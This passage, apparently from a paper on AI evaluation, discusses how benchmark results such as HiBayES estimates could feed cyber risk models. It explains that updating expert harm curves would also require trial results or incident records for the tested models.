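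None of this work estimates a harm parameter. Luettgau and colleagues mention predicting human uplift from automated tests as a future extension, Keller and colleagues estimate only accuracy and capability, and Kearns points out that the 19 sets of questions do not assess safety. Murray and colleagues' cyber risk models convert a given benchmark level into a range of harm estimates, and in the human study the experts disagreed more as the benchmark task got harder. An analyst could already use HiBayES to estimate the probability of each benchmark level and enter those probabilities in the risk model. That would add test noise to the risk estimate, but it would not update the experts' curve relating benchmark level to harm. To update the curve, the analyst would also need trial results or incident records for the same AI models that were tested.
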